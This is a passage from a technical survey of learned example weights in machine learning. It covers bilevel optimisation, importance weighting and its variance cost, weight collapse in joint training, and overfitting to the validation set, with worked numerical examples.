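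The algorithm that Ren and colleagues ran in their experiments divides the weights by their sum, and the lemma fails for that version. Suppose the training targets are 2, −1 and 0.5, and θ has reached 0.99. Only the example with target 2 moves θ towards 1, so it gets all the weight, however small the validation gradient is. A step of size 0.1 then moves θ to 1.09, and the validation loss rises more than 80-fold, from 0.00005 to 0.004. Without the division, θ would have moved to about 0.9903.

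### The same guarantee for training on the validation set

Even where the lemma holds, it concerns only the loss on the validation examples. Training directly on those examples has a stronger guarantee of the same kind. Gradient descent on G with a step size below 2/L never raises G, and its smallest squared gradient shrinks in proportion to 1/T instead of 1/√T.

When Ren and colleagues trained on the clean CIFAR-10 images alone, they got little more than half the look-ahead's accuracy, so the guarantee can't be the reason the look-ahead did well. They say their method also draws on the much larger training set. This is plausible, because every step uses a weighted sum of training gradients with non-negative weights, but the proofs don't use this fact. Bounding the difference between validation loss and test loss requires separate theory.

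### Convergence of lasting weights

The look-ahead weights last for a single step, so the theorem above covers only the model's parameters. When weights persist across steps, the aim is to bring the hypergradient to zero, where no small change in the weights would improve the fully trained model.

Zhou, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper Analysis of Single-Loop Methods for Bilevel Optimization*, studied joint training with one model update per update of the example weights. They assume a strongly convex training loss with condition number κ, roughly the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest. After K updates, the average squared hypergradient is at most of order κ⁵/K with implicit differentiation, so it goes to zero as K grows. With differentiation through one training step, the bound is of order κ³/K + κ². The κ² term does not shrink as K grows, and on some problems the error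 is that large.

The one-step estimate can be wrong about whether to raise or lower an example's weight. Suppose the training loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 0.01 in another, so κ is 100, and the step size is 1. A training example has the gradient (1, 1), and the validation gradient is (1, −0.1). Their inner product is 0.9, so by the one-step estimate the example's weight should rise. But a push in the flat direction moves the finished model 100 times as far as the same push in the steep direction. Including the inverse Hessian changes the product to 1 − 10 = −9, so the weight should fall. Further updates don't correct the error, because each one repeats it.

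Zhou and colleagues also learned weights for handwritten digits with 20% of the labels corrupted. The validation loss fell quickly and then stayed near 0.65, which they attribute to the permanent error. The plateau is weak evidence for that error, since the loss would also level off if no weights could do much better than 0.65.

*TANDEM* proves that its penalty method converges, with an error that shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ updates of the source weights. The theorem requires the penalty coefficient to grow with $T$, but the experiments kept it at 1. Theorems of this type guarantee convergence only to a point where the gradient is zero. Ivanova and Ablin note that such points include very sparse weightings, so convergence doesn't rule out bad weights.

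### The density ratio as a solution

Ivanova and Ablin prove that, in an idealised setting, the best weights for the two-level problem are given by the density ratio, which is the ratio of target to training probability that importance weighting uses.

The guarantees assume unlimited data, so the training and validation losses are both expectations. They also assume that both losses use the same function ℓ, and that anything that can occur in the target data can also occur in the training data. Finally, they assume that the loss is strongly convex, so each weighting produces exactly one trained model.

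The proof is short. Let $\tilde\theta$ be the parameters with the lowest expected loss on the target. By definition, no weights can produce a better model than $\tilde\theta$. With the density ratio as the weights, the training loss becomes

$$\int \ell(\theta; x)\, \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}\, p_{\text{train}}(x)\, dx = \int \ell(\theta; x)\, p_{\text{target}}(x)\, dx$$

which is the target loss. Training therefore ends at $\tilde\theta$, and the density ratio is optimal.

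Here an example x includes its label, so the same formula handles both wrong labels and rare classes. For instance, a photograph of a cat labelled "dog" has zero probability under a correctly labelled target, so its ratio is zero.

The result can fail without coverage. For example, suppose the loss is (θ − x)², the target consists of 0 and 4 in equal parts, and the training data contain only 0 and 2. The density ratio puts all the weight on 0, which gives θ = 0 and an expected target loss of 8. The best weights put all the weight on 2, which never occurs in the target, and give θ = 2 and a loss of 4.

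It can also fail when the training and validation losses differ. Suppose the training and target distributions are identical, with value 0 having probability 2/3 and value 3 having probability 1/3, so the ratio is 1 everywhere. If training uses squared error, the model predicts the mean, 1. If validation uses absolute error, that prediction has an expected loss of 4/3, but removing the 3s from the training data would move the prediction to 0 and reduce the loss to 1. Reward models with example weights adjusted for ranking are a practical case, because their validation objective differs from their training loss.

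With finite data, even the true density ratio will rarely minimise the loss on a given validation sample. An algorithm that started from the true ratio would usually move away from it to fit the sample better, which could raise the expected loss while lowering the validation loss.

Different weights can produce the same model, so the density ratio is not the only solution. An algorithm can solve the two-level problem perfectly and still return weights that look nothing like the ratio.

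### When equal weights are already a solution

If the training data already follow the target distribution, the density ratio is 1 everywhere and there is nothing to correct. *TANDEM*'s proposition about equal source weights covers a similar case, in which each source's training loss matches its validation loss.

The experiments fit the proposition. When none of the seven sources ran out of text, a 160-million-parameter model reached a perplexity of 25.74 with equal weights and 25.43 with learned ones. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. The gain is small, given a standard deviation of about 0.14 over three runs. The learned weights were unequal, which again shows that different weights can do about equally well.

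On a sample of only 300 million tokens, learned weights reduced perplexity from 31.53 to 28.07. Equal weighting drew about 47 million tokens from each source, but the smallest source held only about 8 million, so the model went through it five or six times. Validation loss diverged from training loss on the small sources, and the proposition's condition no longer held. The learned weights gave more than half the total to the two large web collections. The comparison did not include sampling each source in proportion to its size, a simple rule that would also have avoided most of the repetition.

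### The variance cost of importance weighting

Weighting by the exact density ratio makes the training loss correct on average, but noisier. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, measure the cost by the average squared weight:

$$d_2 = \sum_x \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x)^2}{p_{\text{train}}(x)}$$

The variance of the weights is $d_2 - 1$, where $d_2$ is 1 when the two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. With $N$ training examples, the effective sample size is roughly $N/d_2$.

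Take a model fixed in advance, with losses between 0 and 1, and let M be the largest possible weight. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$L_{\text{target}} \le \hat L_{w} + \frac{2M \ln(1/\delta)}{3N} + \sqrt{\frac{2\, d_2 \ln(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

where $\hat L_w$ is the weighted average loss on the training sample. The last two terms are the allowance for chance. The table gives their total for 1,000 training texts and δ = 0.05, when medical texts make up 60% of the target.

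| Medical share of training data | Largest weight | $d_2$ | Effective number | Allowance for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 6 | 3.8 | 265 | 0.16 |
| 1% | 60 | 36 | 28 | 0.59 |

In the last row, the allowance covers more than half the possible range of the loss, so the bound is nearly useless. The allowance also grows when developers choose among models. Choosing the best of a million candidates changes $\ln(1/\delta)$ to $\ln(1{,}000{,}000/\delta)$ and raises the allowance in the middle row from 0.16 to 0.42.

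Cortes and colleagues also give a lower bound that increases with $d_2$, so the dependence on $d_2$ is not just the result of a loose proof. The lower bound applies to weights that have not been rescaled to sum to one.

The weights can also be unlimited in size. If both distributions are bell curves centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 1 for training and 10 for the target, training examples near the centre get a weight of 0.1. In a sample of 1,000, the most extreme example typically lies about 3.4 from the centre and gets a weight of about 30, roughly 300 times as much. A few extreme points therefore strongly influence what the model learns. The variance of the weights is finite only if the training data's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. In a simple two-dimensional classification task, Cortes and colleagues found that importance weighting worked when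 this ratio was 0.75, but when it was 0.3 the error stayed near 50% even with 5,000 examples.

All this assumes the developers know the weights before they see the data. Learned weights depend on the data, so the upper bound does not apply to them. But the variance would remain even if an algorithm recovered the density ratio perfectly.

### A guarantee for wrong labels

Unlike the results above, *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhang, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) proves that learned weights single out mislabelled examples, though under strong assumptions. Each training example keeps a weight between 0 and 1 throughout training, which the algorithm adjusts by one-step look-ahead. The proof assumes two classes labelled +1 and −1, squared-error loss, small training steps, and a very wide network that initially outputs zero for every input.

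Let K(x, x′) be the similarity of two inputs, measured before training as the inner product of the gradients of the network's output on each. Zhang and colleagues' crucial assumption is that K is above some positive number γ whenever the inputs truly belong to the same class, and below −γ whenever they do not.

Because the network starts by outputting zero, its initial error on each example is minus the label. The first change to the weight of example i is then proportional to

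$$y_i \sum_{j=1}^{M} K(x_i, x^v_j)\, y^v_j$$

where $x^v_j$ and $y^v_j$ are the validation inputs and their correct labels. If $x_i$ truly belongs to class +1, every term in the sum is positive, and if it belongs to class −1, every term is negative. The whole expression is therefore positive when the label $y_i$ is correct and negative when it is wrong.

Training begins with an alignment phase, in which correctly labelled examples gain weight and mislabelled ones lose it, until all the weights are exactly 1 or 0. In the filtering phase that follows, the mislabelled examples stay at zero while the network learns to fit the validation set. The signal that drives the weight updates is proportional to the network's errors on that set, so it weakens as the fit improves. Eventually it is no larger than the small terms that the proof neglects, and mislabelled examples can regain weight in this post-filtering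 phase. Zhang and colleagues saw this in a two-class test on handwritten digits, where the weights of mislabelled examples drifted slightly above zero late in training. Freezing the weights once the validation loss levels off would be a sensible precaution.

The theorem depends heavily on the similarity assumption. If it holds, the sign of the sum above gives the true class of every training example before training begins, so developers could simply correct the labels. The theorem shows that look-ahead finds wrong labels when the validation set and the untrained network already reveal them. Zhang and colleagues also prove a version in which all the similarities may be shifted by the same constant, provided the errors on the validation set nearly cancel out. Neither version covers pairs of classes that the network can separate only after learning better features.

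### Models that fit every training example

Weights clearly affect a model that can't fit all its data. A straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the weights determine where. But a large network may be able to classify every training example correctly, in which case it doesn't have to trade accuracy on some examples for accuracy on others, whatever their weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights still matter in that case. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the share of images that a network classified as dogs was no longer clearly related to them. The same happened with a language model trained to recognise paraphrases, although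 it took more than 100 passes, while three or four are typical.

Theory for simpler, linear networks suggests why. The usual classification loss keeps falling as the parameters grow, even after every answer is correct. For an example at distance m from the boundary between the classes, on the correct side, the weighted loss is roughly

$$w\,e^{-rm} = e^{-r\left(m - \frac{\ln w}{r}\right)}$$

where r is the overall size of the parameters. A weight of w thus has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by ln(w)/r. For a weight of 256 this shift is 0.55 when r is 10, but only 0.0055 when r is 1,000. As training continues the shift vanishes, and the boundary settles as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes, whatever their weights.

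Anything that stops the parameters from growing should preserve the effect, and Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty on large parameters preserved some of it. Stopping training early also helped. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and does not penalise large parameters, made no difference. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, preserved some of the effect for reasons they could not determine.

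Removing examples did change the final predictions. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the network favoured the other class, and giving the remaining examples more weight did not restore the balance. This may partly explain why inverse-frequency weights did so badly on Ren and colleagues' unbalanced fours and nines. A small positive weight can lead to a very different model from a weight of zero, because the network will still fit an example with a small weight if it trains for long enough.

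The same distinction limits a later result by Zhai and colleagues (2022), which Zhang and colleagues describe as showing that many weighting schemes may offer no improvement over equal weights in networks of this size. The analysis assumes that every weight settles at a positive value, whereas in the noisy-label theorem the weights of mislabelled examples go to exactly zero. The result also doesn't apply to methods that use learned scores to discard data, such as DataRater and SEAL, or to pretraining in which a model sees each text only once, since training then stops long before the model has fitted all the texts.

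Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained the fading effect and extended the explanation to weights that are optimised along with the model. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), when training stops after a finite number of steps, the weights can still affect how far the boundary lies from the examples and how well the training data match the target.

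When many models fit the training data equally well, minimising validation loss may not determine a single set of example weights or a single model. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022), in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*, showed that the result depends heavily on how the algorithm approximates the hypergradient, and on whether it retrains from scratch after each change of example weights or continues from the current parameters. Two teams with the same data and objective could therefore get different results.

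## Why learned weights collapse onto a few examples

Joint training, which updates the model and the example weights together, also risks weight collapse, in which a few examples end up with almost all the weight. The model then learns almost entirely from those few, however large the training set is. Collapse can happen even when the training data is good and the validation set is not misleading, because it results from how the updates divide a fixed total weight among the examples.

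### Competition for a fixed total

Call the inner product of an example's gradient with the validation gradient its agreement score, $a_i$. Methods that use implicit differentiation put the inverse Hessian between the two gradients. If the algorithm divides the weights by their sum S, raising one example's share lowers all the others. Du, Zhao and Li show that with one-step look-ahead the update is then

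$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \frac{c}{S}\,(a_i - \bar a), \qquad \bar a = \sum_{j} \frac{w_j}{S}\, a_j$$

where c is the product of the two step sizes. A positive score is therefore not enough for an example to gain weight. Its score must also be above the current weighted average. Each gain then raises the average, so some examples that were gaining weight begin to lose it.

The exponential update that Ivanova and Ablin study follows the same rule, except that each weight changes in proportion to its size. If the scores stay fixed and the weights start equal, the normalised weights are

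$$\bar w_i(t) = \frac{e^{a_i t}}{\sum_j e^{a_j t}}$$

where the time t is the number of updates multiplied by the step size. Suppose three examples have scores of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.5.

| Time | Weight of 1.0 | Weight of 0.9 | Weight of 0.5 | Average score | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 3 |
| 2.8 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.005 | 0.97 | 1.7 |
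| 50 | 0.99 | 0.007 | almost 0 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

The second example gains weight until time 2.8, when the average reaches 0.9, and then loses it. By time 50 it has almost no weight, although its score is 90% of the best.

The ratio of two weights is $e^{(a_i - a_j)t}$, so halving the difference between two scores only doubles the time it takes for one example to dominate the other. One example eventually dominates even if the difference is tiny and comes from chance in the validation sample. The effect is also strong in large datasets. If the scores of a million examples are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the effective number of examples falls to about 370,000 by time 10 and 18,000 by time 20.

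If the scores are fixed, the updates maximise the weighted average score, so all the weight ends up on the highest-scoring example unless others tie with it exactly, as copies of the same text would. In the two-level problem, however, the scores change as the model trains. In the one-number model, the example with training target 2 starts with the highest score, but its score turns negative once the model moves past the validation target of 1. Collapse happens when the weights move a long way before the model has trained enough to change the scores.

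### Weights that change faster than the model

Ivanova and Ablin analysed joint training at two extremes. If the weights change very slowly, the model is always close to fully trained for the current weights, so joint training follows the exact algorithm. If the weights change very quickly, they reach their limit while the model has barely changed, and the model then trains on the few examples that still have weight.

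Their argument for why so few remain starts from the condition for the weights to stop changing, which is that all the examples with non-zero weight have the same score. Each score has the form

$$a_i = \nabla f_i^{\top} v, \qquad v = H^{-1}\,\nabla \hat L_{\text{val}}$$

and v is the same for every example. In a model with two parameters, each gradient is a point in a plane, and equal scores mean that the points lie on one straight line. Any two points do, but a third point chosen at random almost never lies on the same line. In general, unless the gradients line up by coincidence, no more examples can keep their weight than the model has parameters.

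That is an upper limit, and often fewer examples keep a non-zero weight. If every example's loss has the same curvature, v does not depend on the weights, so the scores stay fixed and the example with the highest score ends up with all the weight. In a small simulation with five examples and three parameters, the curvature varied between examples, but most random starting points still led to a single non-zero weight.

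The result has several limits. Ivanova and Ablin could not prove that the weights always settle, and in some simulations they oscillated. The bound does not restrict a model that has more parameters than training examples, as many neural networks do. It also assumes that the validation gradient is not zero. When that gradient is zero, every score is also zero, and any set of weights can persist. The one-number model reaches this state if it starts with equal weights and both learning rates are very small. Joint training brings θ to 1 with weights of about 0.52, 0.18 and 0.30, so three examples keep nonzero weight although the model has one parameter.

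Ivanova and Ablin also showed the collapse on a regression problem with 500 training points and two parameters. About half the training points followed one linear rule and the rest followed another, while all 100 validation points followed the first. The exact algorithm gave nearly equal weights to the training points that followed the first rule, whereas joint training kept only a few points. The labels were noisy, and the noise did not average out over so few points. With exact labels, two points that followed the first rule would have been enough to recover it.

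The collapse does not depend on the exponential update, because it also happened when the weights were computed from normalised sigmoid functions and trained by ordinary gradient descent. Between updates 1,000 and 5,000, the weights favoured the relevant half of the training examples and were still well spread, so a model fully trained with them would have been accurate. The actual model changed more slowly than the weights and settled only after they had collapsed.

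### Handwritten digits with 90% wrong labels

A harder test used 8,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Ivanova and Ablin replaced 90% of the labels with a randomly chosen wrong digit. An image of a three was then equally likely to have any of the ten labels, so the labels as a whole carried no information about the images. A model trained with equal weights could do no better than guess. To do better, the algorithm had to use the correctly labelled validation images to find the about 800 training images whose labels were still correct.

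In one experiment, a linear classifier was trained with different ratios of the weights' learning rate to the model's. At ratios from 0.1 to 100, the algorithm found the correct labels, and accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on the correctly labelled images. At lower ratios, the weights had hardly moved after 12,000 updates, and accuracy stayed at around 10%. At higher ratios, the weights collapsed, in the extreme case onto a single image. Accuracy also fell, but it stayed far above what training on one image could achieve, because the model had learned something before the collapse.

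A wide range of ratios worked, but training at a ratio of 0.1 took about 1,000 times as long as at 100. Developers therefore want the highest ratio that avoids collapse, but they don't know in advance where collapse begins. Ivanova and Ablin describe the range of learning rates that are both fast and accurate as very narrow.

When the ratio of the weights' learning rate to the model's exceeded 100, accuracy may have dropped partly because the model had not finished training. The weights' learning rate had reached its cap, so raising the ratio further meant lowering the model's learning rate. But in separate runs with the model's learning rate fixed, high learning rates for the weights also produced collapse and worse results.

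The limit on the number of non-zero weights explains little in this experiment. A linear classifier for ten digits has about 7,840 parameters, so nearly all of the 8,000 images could keep some weight within that limit. The argument from nearly fixed scores better explains a collapse onto one image.

### Concentration within batches

Du, Zhao and Li prove that one example ends up with all the weight under the additive update, assuming that the scores are constant and that one example scores strictly higher than the rest. If the weights can fall to zero, the collapse is complete in finite time. If they have a positive minimum, shrinking the other examples' combined share by a factor of ten can take 1,000 times as long.

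A later proof by Du, Yang and Li shows why nothing reverses the process. With fixed scores, the weighted average changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar a}{dt} = \frac{1}{S^2}\sum_{i}(a_i - \bar a)^2$$

where the sum leaves out the examples held at the minimum weight. A sum of squares can't be negative, so the average never falls, and an example that has dropped below it for good keeps losing weight until it reaches the minimum.

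Constant scores are a strong assumption, so Du, Zhao and Li also measured the concentration in real training runs. They used a weighting network to choose among real and computer-generated images, with the weights normalised in each batch. In batches of 64 or 256 images, the largest weight was between 1/20 and 1/4 of the total, compared with 1/64 or 1/256 if the weights had been equal. When one image has 1/4 of the weight, the effective number of images is below 16, whatever the batch size.

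This concentration also makes the weighting network harder to train. If one image dominates each batch, the network's gradient depends heavily on which image that is, and so varies from batch to batch. Du, Zhao and Li measured this noise by dividing the squared length of the average gradient by the variance between batches. The ratio was about ten times lower for the weighting network than for the image classifier trained alongside it.

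Their remedy combines larger batches with more informative inputs to the weighting network. The inputs include an image's similarity to nearby training and validation images, its distance from the average image of its class, and how often a classifier learned and then forgot it. They tested the combination on four benchmarks in which the training images differ from the validation and test images. In one, every land bird in the original training photographs is in a forest and every waterbird is by water, while the test set shows each kind of bird equally often against both backgrounds.

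| Input to the weighting network | Batch size | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting | – | 68.3% |
| Informative features | 64 | 71.0% |
| Informative features | 256 | 72.7% |
| Informative features | 1,024 | 73.8% |
| Training loss only | 1,024 | 69.9% |
| Raw image | 1,024 | 68.2% |

Larger batches did not improve accuracy when the network received only raw images. With informative features, increasing the batch size from 64 to 1,024 images raised accuracy by almost three points, but the gain was uneven. Accuracy on the bird photographs did not change, while accuracy for classifiers trained on photographs and tested on paintings, cartoons and sketches rose from 64.4% to 71.2%. With batches of 64, the method performed about as well as a simpler baseline that trains a classifier on the validation images and discards the 5% of training images whose labels it assigns the lowest probability.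 That baseline reached 70.9%.

It is unclear how much of the gain comes from reducing collapse. In a larger batch, each image makes up less of the total, so the largest share of the weight falls even if the relative weights stay the same. The validation batches also grew, which made the validation gradient less noisy. Larger batches need more memory. A batch of 256 fitted on one graphics processor, and Du, Zhao and Li left memory-saving methods to future work.

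### Why most runs stop short of a single example

Du, Zhao and Li give three reasons why the weights in their runs did not collapse completely. One is that a heavily weighted example's gradient shrinks as the model fits it, which lowers the example's score. This only helps prevent collapse onto examples that the model can fit. A mislabelled image with a high score may keep a large gradient for a long time.

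The second reason is that training alternates between the model and the weights, so the scores change before the weights reach their limit. The third is that a weighting network's outputs are too smooth to single out one image easily. However, smooth outputs did not prevent accuracy from declining in Du, Yang and Li's safety test.

### Giving the model time to respond

The most direct remedy is to lower the weights' learning rate, which worked on the digits but made training much slower. Updating the weights less often also gives the model time to respond, and it saves computation. Fan, Grangier and Ablin (2024), in *Dynamic Gradient Alignment for Online Data Mixing*, apply the exponential update to whole data sources and change the weights only once every $T_r$ training steps. Each update needs one gradient per source and one for the target data, so with k sources the average cost of a step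 rises by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{k+1}{T_r}$$

With 20 sources and an update every 100 steps, training takes 21% more computation.

Fan and colleagues also train the model on a moving average of the source weights, which smooths out noise from individual batches. If the same source keeps the highest score, the averaged weights still collapse onto it, but a little later. Collapse onto one source is less severe than collapse onto one document, but Fan and colleagues warn that a model can quickly overfit a small source with a large weight. Continued weight updates can correct this, because the source's training gradient shrinks as the model memorises it, and the weight then moves to other sources.

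Driss and colleagues wait much longer before updating the example weights, for a whole segment of training, and after each full run they reset the model but keep the example weights. They got much poorer results with single-step updates, which is consistent with Ivanova and Ablin's theory. But single-step updates also shorten the horizon of the hypergradient, so the comparison can't show whether collapse or short-horizon bias caused the poorer results.

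### Removing the competition

Driss and colleagues also avoid the competition, because their weights do not have to sum to one. Unnormalised weights can still become very unequal, since nothing limits how large any one of them can grow.

Zhang and colleagues avoid this by keeping each weight separately between 0 and 1. In the three-score example, all the scores are positive, so all three weights would rise to 1 and the effective number would stay at 3. But the example with score 0.5 would then count as much as the one with score 1.0. Their method therefore suits datasets with wrong labels, where the aim is to separate good examples from bad ones, better than datasets in which nearly every example helps a little.

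A cap can also work with normalised weights. If no example can have more than c times the equal share of 1/N, the effective number of examples can't fall below N/c. With fixed scores, the N/c highest-scoring examples end up with equal weights and the rest get zero. This is ordinary data selection, and the developers have to choose how much data to keep by setting c.

### Stopping early

Another option is to stop updating the weights before they collapse. Du, Yang and Li found a brief period in which the weights separated good examples from bad ones, but they warn that finding it takes considerable trial and error. Ivanova and Ablin's regression experiment suggests training a new model with the saved weights, since the jointly trained model may not yet reflect those weights.

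Penalising concentration leads to the same difficulty. A natural choice is to add τ times the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, to the weighted average score. With fixed scores, the best weights are then proportional to $e^{a_i/\tau}$, the same weights that the exponential update gives at time 1/τ when it starts from equal weights. In the three-score example, setting τ to 0.1 gives the weights at time 10. Choosing τ is therefore equivalent to choosing when to stop, and the right value depends on the scale of the scores, which changes during training.

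Developers who only need to rank the examples may not have to stop early. With the exponential update, the logarithm of an example's weight is the running total of its scores plus a constant shared by all examples, so the weights keep the same order even after they collapse. At time 50, the example with score 0.9 still has almost 500 million times the weight of the one with score 0.5. With the additive update and a minimum weight of zero, both weights eventually become exactly zero and no longer show which example was better.

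## Overfitting the validation set

Learned weights can also overfit the validation set even when they are well spread across the training examples. The validation set is a finite sample, so some of its patterns are due to chance. Weights that fit those patterns lower the validation loss without improving the model, which widens the sampling gap.

### Estimating a mean

The problem can be solved exactly in a simple case where the model is a single number θ and the loss on an example x is (θ − x)². The 10,000 training examples and 25 validation examples all come from one distribution with mean μ and variance 1, so the weights have nothing to correct.

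For a given θ, the expected loss on a new example is

$$L_{\text{val}}(\theta) = 1 + (\theta - \mu)^2$$

The 1 is the variance of the example itself, which no model can remove. The measured validation loss splits in the same way around the validation mean $\bar v$:

$$\hat L_{\text{val}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{25}\sum_{j=1}^{25}(v_j - \bar v)^2 + (\theta - \bar v)^2$$

With equal weights, θ is the training mean. The mean of 10,000 independent examples has variance 1/10,000, so the true loss averages 1.0001. The validation examples were not used to choose θ, so the validation loss also averages 1.0001.

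Now suppose the algorithm optimises the weights fully. Only the second term of the validation loss depends on θ, and it is zero at $\theta = \bar v$, which the weights can achieve as long as $\bar v$ lies between the smallest and largest training examples. This leaves the first term, the mean squared distance of the validation examples from $\bar v$. Their mean squared distance from μ averages 1, and their mean squared distance from $\bar v$ is smaller by $(\bar v - \mu)^2$, which averages 1/25. The validation loss therefore averages 0.96. The true loss averages 1 + 1/25 = 1.04, so the sampling gap is 0.08.

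| Distance moved from training mean to validation mean | Validation loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0001 | 1.0001 |
| 10% | 0.9925 | 1.0005 |
| 50% | 0.9700 | 1.0100 |
| 100% | 0.9600 | 1.0400 |

Stopping halfway gives three-quarters of the improvement in validation loss and does a quarter of the harm. The true loss is lowest only 0.25% of the way along, where θ would end up if the 25 examples were simply added to the training set.

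Small changes to the weights are enough to do this damage. The validation mean typically differs from μ by 0.2. Weights proportional to 1 + 0.2(x − μ) move the model that far, giving 1.4 to an example two units above μ and 0.6 to one two units below. The effective number of examples falls only from 10,000 to about 9,600, so a check for weight collapse would not detect the problem.

The first hypergradient is already almost pure noise. It depends on the distance from θ to the validation mean (typically 0.2), when it should depend on the distance from θ to μ (typically 0.01).

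The gap depends on how many independent ways the weights can move the model, not on how many weights there are. Here, even 10,000 weights can move only one number, the estimated mean. If the model had to estimate d such means, each adding its own squared error, the gap would be 2d/25. Using one weight per source or a small weighting function reduces the number of independent ways.

Real training data usually need correcting. If the training distribution's mean differs from μ by b, equal weights give a true loss of 1.0001 + b², while fully optimised weights still give 1.04. Optimising therefore helps when b is more than about 0.2. With 2,500 validation examples, that threshold would be about 0.02.

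### Sensitivity to one validation example

For neural networks there are only upper bounds. In *Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2021) derived one for methods that follow the hypergradient. They treat example weights as a kind of hyperparameter, a setting that ordinary training does not adjust.

Their proof relies on stability. An algorithm is β-stable if replacing any one validation example changes the resulting model's expected loss, on any example, by at most β. The expected sampling gap is then also at most β. If we replace one validation example with a fresh one and rerun the algorithm, the new model was not fitted to the old example, so its loss there is an unbiased estimate of its true loss. The original model's loss on the old example is part of the validation loss, and the two models' expected losses on that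 example differ by at most β. In the mean example, replacing one of the 25 validation examples moves θ by 1/25 of the difference between the old example and the new one.

The algorithm that Bao and colleagues analyse updates the weights T times, each time using one validation example chosen at random. Before each update, it trains the model for K steps from the same starting point, and then unrolls those steps. If update t has a step size of at most c/t, then

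$$\beta = \frac{2cL^2}{M}\left[\frac{1}{q}\left(\Big(\frac{Ts}{2cL^2}\Big)^{q} - 1\right) + 1\right]$$

Here M is the number of validation examples, s is the range of the loss, and L is the most the trained model's loss can change per unit change in the weights. The power q is between 0 and 1, and is higher when the loss curves more sharply as the weights change. The bound falls as 1/M and rises roughly as $T^q$. In a mild case with s = L = 1, c = ½ and q = 1/3, the bound after 1,000 updates is about 28/M, which is 0.14 with 200 validation examples and 0.006 with 5,000.

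The number of training steps K enters through L and q. If the training loss has curvature of at most C, one step of size α can multiply the distance between two models by up to 1 + αC. A small difference in weights can therefore grow exponentially during training, and L² is of order $(1+\alpha C)^{2K}$. With αC = 0.1, this factor is about 7 after 10 steps and 200,000 after 64. The theorem requires c to be no more than s/(2L²), so it covers long training runs only if the step size for the weights is tiny. The theorem is better evidence that overfitting grows with K than of how large the gap will be.

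If the training loss is convex, the exponential growth disappears, because a small enough gradient step never moves two models further apart. Each step can add to the difference that the weights cause but can't magnify the existing difference, so L grows in proportion to K and the bound grows as K². If the loss is strongly convex, each step also shrinks existing differences, and the bound stops growing with K.

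### Choosing from a fixed list

A more cautious way to use the validation set is to write down T sets of weights in advance, train a model with each, and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. Bao and colleagues show that the expected sampling gap is then at most

$$s\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{2M}}$$

With M validation examples, a single model's measured loss typically differs from its true loss by an amount of order 1/√M. The largest underestimate among T models is bigger, but it grows very slowly with T. For a loss between 0 and 1 and 1,000 candidates, the bound on this underestimate is 0.13 with 200 validation examples and 0.026 with 5,000. With a million candidates and 200 examples, it is only 0.19.

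This bound holds only if developers fix the list before they look at any validation results. A gradient method breaks that condition at its first update, because it uses the validation loss of the current weights to choose the next ones.

But a fixed list overfits less partly because it fits the validation set less closely. If developers draw 1,000 random weightings in the mean example, with each weight uniform between 0 and 1, the best one moves θ only about 0.02 towards a validation mean that is typically 0.2 away. Bao and colleagues prove that the number of random candidates needed to reach a reasonably low validation loss grows exponentially with the number of hyperparameters.

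Using 25 times as many validation examples divides the bound for a fixed list by 5 and the bound for the gradient method by about 25. In the mild case above, the two bounds are nearly equal at 200 examples, but the gradient method's bound is much lower at 5,000. Since both are upper limits, they don't show which method has the smaller gap in practice.

### Two thousand weights from 200 digits

Bao and colleagues also tested both methods on MNIST, with 2,000 training images, 200 validation images and 1,000 test images. They gave half of the training images wrong labels. Each training image had its own weight, a free parameter passed through a sigmoid to keep it between 0 and 1. The classifier was a network with one hidden layer of 256 units. The results are averages over five runs.

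When the algorithm made many weight updates with many training steps before each, the validation loss kept falling while the test loss rose. With few updates and few training steps, the weights underfitted the validation set. When Bao and colleagues lowered the model's learning rate to 0.1, overfitting required 1,024 training steps per update. This fits the theory, in which a smaller learning rate needs more training steps per update to produce the same gap between validation and test loss.

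Random search, which chooses from a list of random candidates, never overfitted, but its validation and test losses were both higher than those of the hypergradient method. With fewer hyperparameters, the two methods reached similar validation losses, but the hypergradient method had the higher test loss because it overfitted more. The hypergradient method therefore seems worth the risk of overfitting mainly when there are too many weights for random search.

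These curves show loss, which can rise even if the model makes no more mistakes.

### Joint training

Most practical methods train the model and the example weights together instead of restarting the model before every weight update. Ding, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *On Stability and Generalization of Bilevel Optimization Problem*, extended the stability analysis to this joint training. If the training and validation losses are strongly convex, and the model and the weights alternate single steps, the bound is of order 1/M however long training lasts.

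The bound grows exponentially with the number of updates if both losses are merely convex, and more slowly than the number of updates if neither is convex. The theorem for non-convex losses requires step sizes that shrink during training, whereas the one for convex losses allows constant step sizes, so the difference between the bounds does not mean that convexity makes overfitting worse.

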